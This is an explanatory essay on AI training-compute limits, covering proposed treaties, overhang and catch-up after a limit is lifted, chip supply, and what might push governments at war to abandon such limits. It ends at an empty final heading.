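# Lifting limits on AI training compute in wartime: whether it would be rational and how it could be prevented

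## What is a limit on training compute, and what counts as lifting it suddenly?

A limit on training compute is a legal ceiling on how much calculation a developer may use to make any one artificial intelligence (AI) model. National law or an international agreement could set it. Supporters want the limit to slow or halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until somebody knows how to control it. Opponents fear that a country that restricts its own developers will fall behind its rivals. War would increase that fear, and a government that had accepted the limit in peacetime might drop it within days. Whether that would be rational, and how it could be prevented, depends partly on what the limit restricts and how it can end.

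### What the limit counts

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights a little, and repeats. Pre-training, the first stage, uses huge general datasets. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference and doesn't change the weights. A compute limit applies only to training, so people could keep using existing models.

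Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) The total depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are, how much of their capacity does useful work, and how long they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) works out the time needed by sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. At half their peak speed in a fast 8-bit format, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in under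 three hours, so only law and inspection would keep its owner within a limit at that level.

Limiting training compute is an indirect way for regulators to limit what AI models can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. A developer can estimate the training FLOP in advance, and an inspector can check the estimate against the hardware.

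That hardware is expensive, specialised and hard to hide. Scher and colleagues judge that the physical footprint and power draw of a centre with 100,000 H100s would reveal it, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Finding fewer than about a hundred chips would be quite difficult. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists Nvidia and Huawei among the handful of companies that design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few that manufacture them.

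Compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a level of capability that once took about 240 times as much compute. A fixed limit on compute therefore doesn't freeze capability, and freezing it would also require restricting research.

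### Two proposed regimes

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have written a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it and together form its Executive Council. The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report it beforehand, open its code and data to inspection, use only techniques on an approved list and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

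A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of those models can't be recalled, because their makers published the weights and anyone can run them. The drafters still think it is feasible to stop people from substantially improving them.

These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by then. The ceiling is deliberately below existing practice to leave a buffer against better algorithms. To make it enforceable, each state would have to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run permitted models on them.

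The treaty is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible tests include years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and strong controls on misuse. The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story by the AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit known for its earlier forecast *AI 2027*. The project presents the plan as a recommendation, with superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto (2026) sets out the timetable in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their large holdings of chips, all new training stops, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to verify that the chips are only running existing models.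 Most of the world joins by the end of the year. Training restarts in 2030, with almost all research open to view. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the parties pause again, and a cautious scale-up towards superintelligence resumes in 2040. The project's own estimates of the chance that anything like this happens range from 3 to 15 percent.

They prefer a planned restart to an indefinite halt because they expect any such treaty to collapse eventually. In a passage reproduced in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they argue that it is better for the race to resume early "under good conditions" than later in chaos.

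Plan A is a compute limit in the strict sense only during the pause of 2029. From 2030 the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate, and progress comes mainly from larger training runs. Tom Davidson, a critic sympathetic to the plan, points out in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the deal holds back software while the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. Lifting the limits would therefore mean different things under the two agreements. Leaving the Scher draft would free a state's developers to train bigger models on chips that had been under inspection, while leaving Plan A in the mid-2030s would free them to use forbidden algorithms on far more chips than exist today.

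### What is in force in December 2026

No government is known to have a general cap on training compute in force. Several kinds of rule are easy to mistake for one because some of them use the same unit.

A reporting or testing rule imposes duties on developers who train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify, test and report, but may continue training. Similarly, a 2025 US Senate bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Repealing such a rule would not allow larger training runs, because the rule doesn't prevent them.

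Export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips. They can leave a foreign rival short of compute, but they don't limit how much of its own compute a domestic developer uses. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) defends them as a way to preserve America's technological and security advantages over China. An executive can also change compute policy quickly, as happened with these controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed the decision.

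Pre-release access lets officials or outside evaluators examine a model before the public gets it, but only after training is over. The US government has declined to go further, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed somewhat more on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists compulsory risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. These are only proposals, and they would limit the speed of AI development without setting a fixed ceiling on compute.

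The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is probably the closest thing to a cap among bills in any legislature. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills against superintelligence in Britain as well. According to The Standard, the House version would stop all training, modification and fine-tuning of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Its threshold is ten times that of the Scher draft. A secretary could adjust the threshold every year, and an administration that wanted to end the pause could try to set up the department quickly, with no further vote on the pause itself.

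Neither version of the bill got out of committee. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump could veto it, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that at today's level of concern it would be hard to find the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override him. Any claim about lifting a compute limit therefore rests on proposals, models and comparisons with other arms limits.

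### How a limit can end

Lifting a limit here means any act or lapse that removes it for a state's own developers. It is sudden if it happens within days or a few months. A limit can end overnight while the treaty behind it remains formally in force, so legal form matters less than one might expect.

| How the limit ends | What happens | Is it sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A legislature or an executive strikes out the domestic rule | Often: a decree can take a day, a statute usually takes longer |
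| Expiry | The end date arrives and nobody renews the limit | In law yes, but everyone knew the date |
| Relaxation condition | An event agreed in advance raises the limit | Only if the whole limit goes in one step |
| Withdrawal | A state leaves the treaty under its withdrawal clause | Depends on the notice the clause demands |
| Suspension | A state stops performing its duties but remains a party | Yes |
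| Court ruling | Judges find the rule unlawful | Yes, unless they delay the effect |
| Open violation | A government tells its developers to go ahead, or stops enforcing the rule | Yes |
| Secret evasion | A state trains above the limit while others comply | For the others, at the moment they find out |

One treaty can go through several of these. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. The suspension was abrupt, but the expiry was foreseeable.

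It is hard to say whether a limit that expires on a known date is lifted suddenly. A developer that knows the date can order chips, plan the training run and hire people beforehand, so the jump may be larger than after an unexpected repeal, but rival states have had the same warning. A developer that secretly evades the limit may need months or years to assemble hidden chips and train on them, but its rivals get no warning during that time. Arms controllers call it a breakout when one party exceeds the limit in this way while the others still comply.

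The Scher draft contains another way to lift the limit suddenly. Changing a threshold normally requires the agreement of both the United States and China. But the head of the treaty's technical body may change thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, and the change stands for thirty days unless a council member vetoes it. The drafters presumably meant this power for tightening limits, but the wording doesn't restrict it to that, and in a war someone could also cite a security risk as a reason to raise them.

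### When lifting leads to rapid progress

Suddenly lifting a limit on training compute need not produce a sudden advance in AI. In the AI Impacts essay *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that restricting compute now leads to faster progress later if and only if two conditions hold. First, governments must suddenly reverse the policy, or developers must suddenly evade it. Second, progress must be able to largely catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

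For the catch-up condition, Stein-Perlman describes two simplified pictures. In one, the level of progress that is possible keeps rising during the pause, because chips get cheaper and methods improve, and a developer jumps to that level once the law allows. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves the developer permanently three years behind where it would have been. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them but says he doesn't know where.

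The overhang is the gap a developer could quickly close. Stein-Perlman suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. For example, a laboratory that could immediately do a useful training run a hundred times larger than the law permits has an overhang of two. An overhang of any size is harmless if the limit is stable and nobody can evade it. Stein-Perlman considers the sudden disappearance of a limit plausible but far from inevitable. One possible trigger he names is a "Sputnik moment", in which a rival's visible success frightens a government into changing its mind. He advises anyone designing a limit to decide early how it will end, and ideally to let it rise in steps.

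## How fast would AI advance once the limit was gone?

Stein-Perlman's two simplified pictures give very different answers. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, and in the other, it jumps to where it would have been without the limit. Suppose a law freezes the largest permitted training run at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years. The biggest runs had probably passed that level by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth merely resumed, the largest run a year after the lifting would use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If developers caught up completely, four years of growth would bring it to 5⁴ times the frozen level, or about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 125 times as much as in the first case.

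Stein-Perlman expects something in between, partly because developers learn from each large run how to do a larger one. In his example, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. A pause prevents these intermediate runs, so a developer that jumped to the larger size afterward would probably waste some compute on mistakes a smaller run would have exposed.

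AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, generate useful data and speed up research. Frightening capabilities can slow it by provoking public opposition, but according to the AI Impacts essay, the overall effect is to speed it up. Developers miss some of that benefit during a pause, so full catch-up is less realistic than the simple picture implies.

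A limit on training alone, however, would leave several of the loops running. Developers could still sell access to existing models, collect data from users and use the models for research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, has recently doubled about every month when valued at market prices. A developer would have these agents as soon as a pause ended, but they would be no better than when it began.

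### Precedents from other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases of catch-up growth and found none. He went through several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and from an earlier AI Impacts project with 21 case studies of technological records. A qualifying case needed a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The growth also had to come from better inputs that had accumulated in the meantime, as chips might during an AI pause.

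The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into military work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record still didn't quite return to its pre-war trend, and progress soon paused again. Few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars, and Heninger suspects that a more important technology would have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner and improved more smoothly.

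Other candidates failed for different reasons. Optical cables have almost exactly the right curve, but the pause came from a technical obstacle, because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. American Prohibition was a real ban that was later repealed, and industrial methods improved a great deal between 1920 and 1933, but Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after. Consumption was lower after repeal than before the ban, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

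He offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely repeal a ban completely. For example, when biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, strict guidelines replaced it. Bans also drive away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. A ban on a technology also reduces demand for its inputs, so they improve more slowly too.

Heninger's survey is weaker evidence about a wartime lifting than it first appears. The point about incomplete repeal is relevant mainly to how likely a full lifting is, and much less to what would happen afterward. A government at war could also replace lost private investment with public money, and order or pay specialists to return. None of Heninger's cases involves a state urgently trying to catch up. The survey is still a good reason not to assume by default that progress would catch up completely.

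### How many chips would be waiting?

The most serious objection to reasoning from Heninger's cases is that compute may keep getting cheaper during an AI pause. He doubts its price would fall as fast as before, because AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for Google's specialised TPU chips. How much demand for chips would remain depends on what the limit allows. Under both the Scher draft and Plan A, companies could keep running AI models for customers, so they would still have a reason to buy chips.

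According to Epoch AI, the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. After three more years at that rate, the same budget would buy about 3.3 times as much. Total AI computing capacity has grown faster because buyers have also been spending more. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, and three years at that rate would multiply it by about 18. These figures are approximate, and most of the 90 percent intervals for individual chip types in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of two.

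An 18-fold increase is much less than the 125-fold increase in training compute that three lost years would have brought. Developers have been increasing the size of their runs faster than the world has been adding chips, partly by training for longer. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months is usually a poor choice, because a developer that started later would have better chips and methods and finish with a stronger model. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length in about 2027.

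A government could make up part of the difference by taking chips from other uses. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that specialist laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic used only a small fraction of the capacity in operation. Google, Meta and other companies around the world held much of the rest. A state could requisition only the chips on its own territory, and chips in scattered buildings are harder to use for a single training run. Even so, a large reserve exists before any pause, and a cap on chips as well as training would stop it from growing.

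### Would better methods be waiting too?

Methods could accumulate as well as chips. The commonly cited estimate of algorithmic progress is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that estimate comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of about sixfold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds between 16-fold and 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same.

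The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The MIRI figure tracks the model that used the least compute to reach a given level of capability, which another model may already have reached. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute. Distillation helps a trailing developer match existing models, but it is less clear that it would help anyone surpass them after a worldwide pause. Gundlach's low figure leaves out improvements in training data, which Ho suspects account for most of the progress.

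Compounding makes the uncertainty much worse. Over three years, the ends of Ho's range imply that a training run would become as effective as one using between 8 and 125,000 times as much compute at the start. That range is too wide to plan around. The calculation also assumes that research continues normally during the pause, which the Scher draft is meant to prevent.

Even if researchers were free to work, they might discover less without large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small language model and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. They then trained models of several sizes to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the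 LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they attribute 88 percent of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Both changes matter more in larger runs. If future progress is similar, a limit on compute would also slow the improvement of algorithms. Ho finds the argument plausible but notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and no more than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, while the conclusions reach to around 10²³. The experiments also did not test the effect of better data.

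*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is less reassuring for supporters of a limit. It lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The Scher draft would allow clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside its monitored facilities. Barnett's estimates exclude failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so they understate the compute the innovations required. But researchers who were short of compute would presumably learn to use less of it.

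These two results are compatible, because a small team may be able to invent a method with little compute even if most of the benefit appears only in a large run. Barnett estimates that the original Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the Scher ceiling, yet the design's biggest gains came later and at much greater scale. During a pause, researchers could therefore collect promising ideas without knowing which were valuable. Once the limit was lifted, developers would need some months to test them on large clusters, and a few might prove far more valuable than anyone expected.

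The importance of methods also depends on what has driven progress in the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of 7.5. If that is right, a compute limit would hold back the strongest models quite effectively, and lifting it would have a large effect. But Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

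### When AI systems do the research

The estimates so far assume that progress after the limit was lifted would be roughly like progress before. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay considers a more extreme case, in which AI systems can do most AI research themselves, so that better systems find better methods, which produce still better systems. He calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion. Plan A would hold back the explosion by agreement while the world continued to build data centres, and Davidson asks how fast it would go if the agreement collapsed.

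Davidson starts from the Plan A scenario, in which the stock of compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030. By the start of 2033 it has grown about 100-fold. Another year at that rate, followed by six years at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, multiplies it by roughly another 100 by 2040. Davidson then applies an estimate from the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase in compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times faster. The two tenfold increases by 2033 give a speed-up of 5², or 25, and the four by 2040 give 5⁴, or 625, which he rounds to about 600.

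The multiplier of five is a judgment, and the result depends heavily on it:

| | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with 2030 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Speed-up if each tenfold increase gives a factor of 5 | 25 times | 625 times |
| Time for what would have taken a year | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed-up if each tenfold increase gives a factor of 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
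| Time for what would have taken a year | 3 months | 23 days |

The growth of compute is also uncertain. In the scenario, compute grows by between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2034, and Davidson uses the midpoint. With the multiplier still at five, the lower rate would give a speed-up of about 240 by 2040 and the higher one about 1,600. The scenario's early growth is faster than anything in the current data. If the stock of compute instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, it would be about 18 times larger after three years, and the speed-up in 2033 would be about 7.

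The year that these numbers divide is also an assumption, since nobody knows how long an intelligence explosion would take at 2030 levels of compute, or whether one would happen at all. Ho says the condition for one is high enough returns on research effort, and existing estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If big advances need big training runs, a shortage of compute might stop the process early. A team from the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

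That finding makes an explosion less likely today but doesn't make a late collapse of Plan A any safer. If compute is the bottleneck, a decade of building data centres would relieve it. Davidson makes the same point, that the accumulated chips could allow a rapid explosion that otherwise wouldn't have occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepts the basic concern. In a July 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, summarised in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that racing might resume with ten or even a hundred times more compute than without a deal, and would go faster as a result. To reduce this risk, the plan would make the newer data centres easy to destroy.

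Under Plan A, companies would also have to publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use, so published but forbidden methods would accumulate. Davidson expects that a state that broke the deal would gain a big advantage almost instantly by using all of them. That seems right for techniques that change how an existing model runs, but those that change how a model learns would still require a training run.

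### How long until a stronger model?

For a government at war, the time to the first stronger model may matter more than the eventual rate of progress. That time is at least the length of the training run. The table below gives this length for H100s running at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the speed assumed earlier. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

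| Size of the run | With 100,000 H100s | With 1.5 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days | 19 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 months | 8 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | More than 3 years | 11 weeks |

Training a model just past the old limit would gain the government nothing if stronger models from before the treaty were still in use. The Scher draft sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. A site like Colossus 2 could pass that in about eleven minutes, but the resulting model would be far weaker than those of 2026. A new model trained from scratch would probably need 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP to be clearly better than those models, unless methods had improved a lot in the meantime. Real clusters also run slower than the ideal speeds in the table. At half the listed speed, the largest site would need between two weeks and five months to train such a model.

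Before the training run, the developer has to free the chips from other tasks, remove or reconfigure any monitoring equipment, prepare data and test its methods at increasing scale. Afterwards it has to adapt the model to useful tasks and check that it works. There is no good measurement of how quickly an organisation could do this after years without a large run. If preparation takes one to three months and the work afterwards takes one to two, the whole process, including the run, would take roughly three to ten months.

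Further training of an existing model could be quicker. It generally takes much less compute than the original training, and it can improve the model a lot. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought about as much improvement as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A developer with suitable data and a current team might have a better model within weeks.

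At the slow end, a country without enough chips in one place would first have to build a data centre. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

| Situation when the limit goes | Probable delay before a stronger model |
|---|---|
| Forbidden methods are public and work on existing models | Days to weeks |
| An existing model can be trained further, with data and staff ready | Several weeks to three months |
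| A new model is needed, and a very large data centre is available | Three to ten months |
| The specialists have dispersed and need to be brought back | Perhaps a year or more |
| A large data centre has to be built | More than two years |

The ranges are judgments based on published data about chips and training runs, and the dispersal of staff is the hardest part to estimate. Advance warning would shorten most of the delays, which would leave rival states less time to respond.

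Full catch-up would take longer than any of these delays, because developers would need experience from each large run to carry out the next. War could especially slow that later growth. The first new model would use chips already installed, but a conflict that stopped chip production in Taiwan would make it much harder to build the clusters for its successors.

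## What would make a government want to lift the limit in wartime?

A stronger model would take weeks at best, and more often months, to train, so a government would rarely lift the limit to win the next battle. It would be more likely to lift it if it expected a long war or feared that a rival had already started training. No government has fought a war under a general compute limit, so the scenarios here are based on argument and proposed agreements.

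### War between two parties to the agreement

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that a direct military conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible. It would also increase the pressure for more advanced AI, because either side may think such AI would bring a decisive advantage. Barnett is writing about the chances of negotiating a limit, but war would cause much the same problems for an existing one. The Scher draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors at the data centres, and neither government would leave enemy officials there for long.

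Once the inspectors had gone, each side would know much less about what the other was doing with its chips. A government would have no new evidence that the enemy was training a stronger model, but it would have to plan for the possibility. Each week of delay might give the enemy a week's lead. Still, the government wouldn't have to start training on the first day. It could use some of the delay to recall specialists and prepare data while its intelligence services looked for signs of a large training run by the enemy.

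War also weakens one of the main reasons to comply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the parties can't switch off each other's chips, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others. Two countries at war have probably already lost most of their trade with each other, although each would still care what its allies thought.

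Plan A might leave even less time, because it deliberately makes the newer data centres easy to destroy. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this could encourage a state to strike first, seize the chips or destroy them after a false alarm. A government that expected to lose its best data centres within days would have to decide almost immediately what to do with them.

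### War with a state outside the agreement

Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO. If NATO then went to war with Russia, which would be outside the agreement, NATO governments would probably be under less pressure to lift the limit. If Russia had few advanced chips, it couldn't soon train a better model than those NATO countries were already running. Inspectors would still be visiting Chinese data centres, so NATO governments would keep receiving evidence that China, their strongest competitor in AI, was complying. Lifting the limit would give them an advantage over an enemy that was already behind, but it would also give China a reason to resume training.

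That changes if the competitor is helping the enemy. If Western governments suspected China of giving Russia chips or access to secret models, for example, they would have much the same fear as in a war with China itself. Without such a suspicion, they would probably have months to decide and could first ask the other parties for a limited exemption. A government that was losing badly might not wait for an answer, because it would fear defeat more than China's later reaction.

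### Discovery of a rival's secret programme

A government that discovers a rival's secret programme may learn where the chips are without learning what they have produced. According to Barnett, a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. If training had not finished, the government could demand that the rival dismantle the site, or could attack it. If training had finished, a promise to delete the model would be worth little, and the government would be much more tempted to train a competitor.

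The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. Half a percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would equal about 100,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. A government that discovered the diverted chips might therefore be unable to tell whether it had several months to respond or no time at all.

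A government could also be wrong about an enemy's whole programme. Barnett notes that states may keep AI chips at sensitive military sites and refuse to let inspectors in. Diplomats could argue for months about an unexplained military data centre in peacetime, but during a war it might be enough to convince a cabinet that the enemy had broken the agreement. Governments would still start with better information under a compute agreement with inspectors than under many arms treaties, since Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight.

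### An outside state with enough chips

In a case that Finke considers representative, a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build the facilities. The parties need enough warning to stay ahead. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four. Finke therefore recommends that a party give four months' notice before withdrawing.

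The four months depend on where the limit is set. Finke assumes a limit of roughly what a single American data centre contributes to one of today's largest training runs. The Scher limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far lower, and a thousand H100s could reach it in about 12 days. An outsider could fit that many chips into an existing building, so construction would give no warning. However, the resulting model would be too weak to worry the parties, and a run large enough to worry them would require a site more like the one Finke assumes.

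This case would be harder to handle during a war. In peacetime, the parties could use trade restrictions and diplomatic pressure to keep chips away from the outsider, and Finke expects them to press it to join. If the parties were fighting each other, each might prefer to recruit the outsider as an ally, and perhaps supply it with chips.

### A striking foreign success

A foreign laboratory might demonstrate an unexpected AI system, such as one that can break into well-defended military networks. Other governments would learn that such a system is possible, but perhaps not how its makers built it. They might easily assume that the makers had cheated, even if the makers had followed the rules and used better data and algorithms. The surprise might also come from a kind of AI that the limit doesn't cover. AI Impacts raises this issue about rules aimed mainly at language models.

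The size of a country's usual lead would affect how its government reacted to a rival catching up. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the limit kept American developers from improving their models while Chinese developers caught up, the first Chinese model to match the American ones could cause a panic in Washington even if China had followed the rules.

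Inspectors under the Scher draft might need weeks to explain the success, and the public would demand a response within days. In wartime the inspectors might have no access.

### A change of leader

A new leader may want to lift the limit even without new information about a rival. Friedman argues that inspections can detect a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as its leadership and relative power change. An election gives other states months of warning because they can hear what the candidates promise. They may get no warning if a leader dies or is overthrown in a coup.

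The successor may also be less frightened of AI than the person who signed. Finke assumes that the parties would take the risk from AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke links such beliefs to states' willingness to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive. A leader who came to power in the middle of a war, years after the scare that led to the agreement, might see the limit only as a restriction that an earlier government had accepted.

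### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan between the United States and China, the two main parties to the proposed agreements, would also deprive both of most of their supply of new advanced chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay whose author claims no expertise on China, argues that such a war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI. One side or the other would probably destroy much of the island's chip industry. The essay cites an estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much more pessimistic one in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

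Even the shorter interruption, if it stopped deliveries completely for 20 months, would leave the world with about a fifth of the AI computing capacity it would have had at the recent rate of growth. The loss would be somewhat smaller if Intel, SMIC and TSMC's factory in Arizona continued to produce, as they might.

It is much less clear whether the United States or China would gain on the other. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage, since China also relies on Taiwanese chips and Washington would stop selling it American ones. China's own chip factories would probably suffer less disruption, but their chips aren't yet very competitive. A lot would depend on how fast each country could expand production at home, and on whether they bombed or hacked each other's factories.

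A shortage of chips could push a government either to keep the limit or to lift it. One reason to keep it is that armed forces could use the same chips to run existing models, for example to analyse intelligence or plan supplies. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy 1.5 million H100s for about 11 weeks. If one copy of a model needs 16 chips, those chips could instead run more than 90,000 copies. The enemy would also have 11 weeks to attack the site, and the owner couldn't replace the chips it lost.

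On the other hand, a government that can't buy more chips may see better models as the only way to get more from the chips it has. The side with more chips may also want to use its advantage before the other side expands production. These reasons seem strongest for smaller steps, such as training an existing model further or using forbidden algorithms, because such steps would take fewer chips away from the war. A severe shortage might therefore lead a government to drop the restrictions on research and further training well before it attempted a huge new training run.

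Negotiations over Taiwan could create a deadline too. The essay suggests that China might use a blockade to win concessions, and that the United States might loosen export controls or even share chip-making technology in a settlement. American officials who expected such a deal might want to train a stronger model before China received the chips, while Chinese officials would have a reason to wait for them.

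The limit might be harder to enforce after the war, even if both governments still wanted it. Barnett notes that tracking new chips depends on only a few factories making them, and governments that had lost access to Taiwan would probably pay for factories in many other places.

### How likely is a breakdown?

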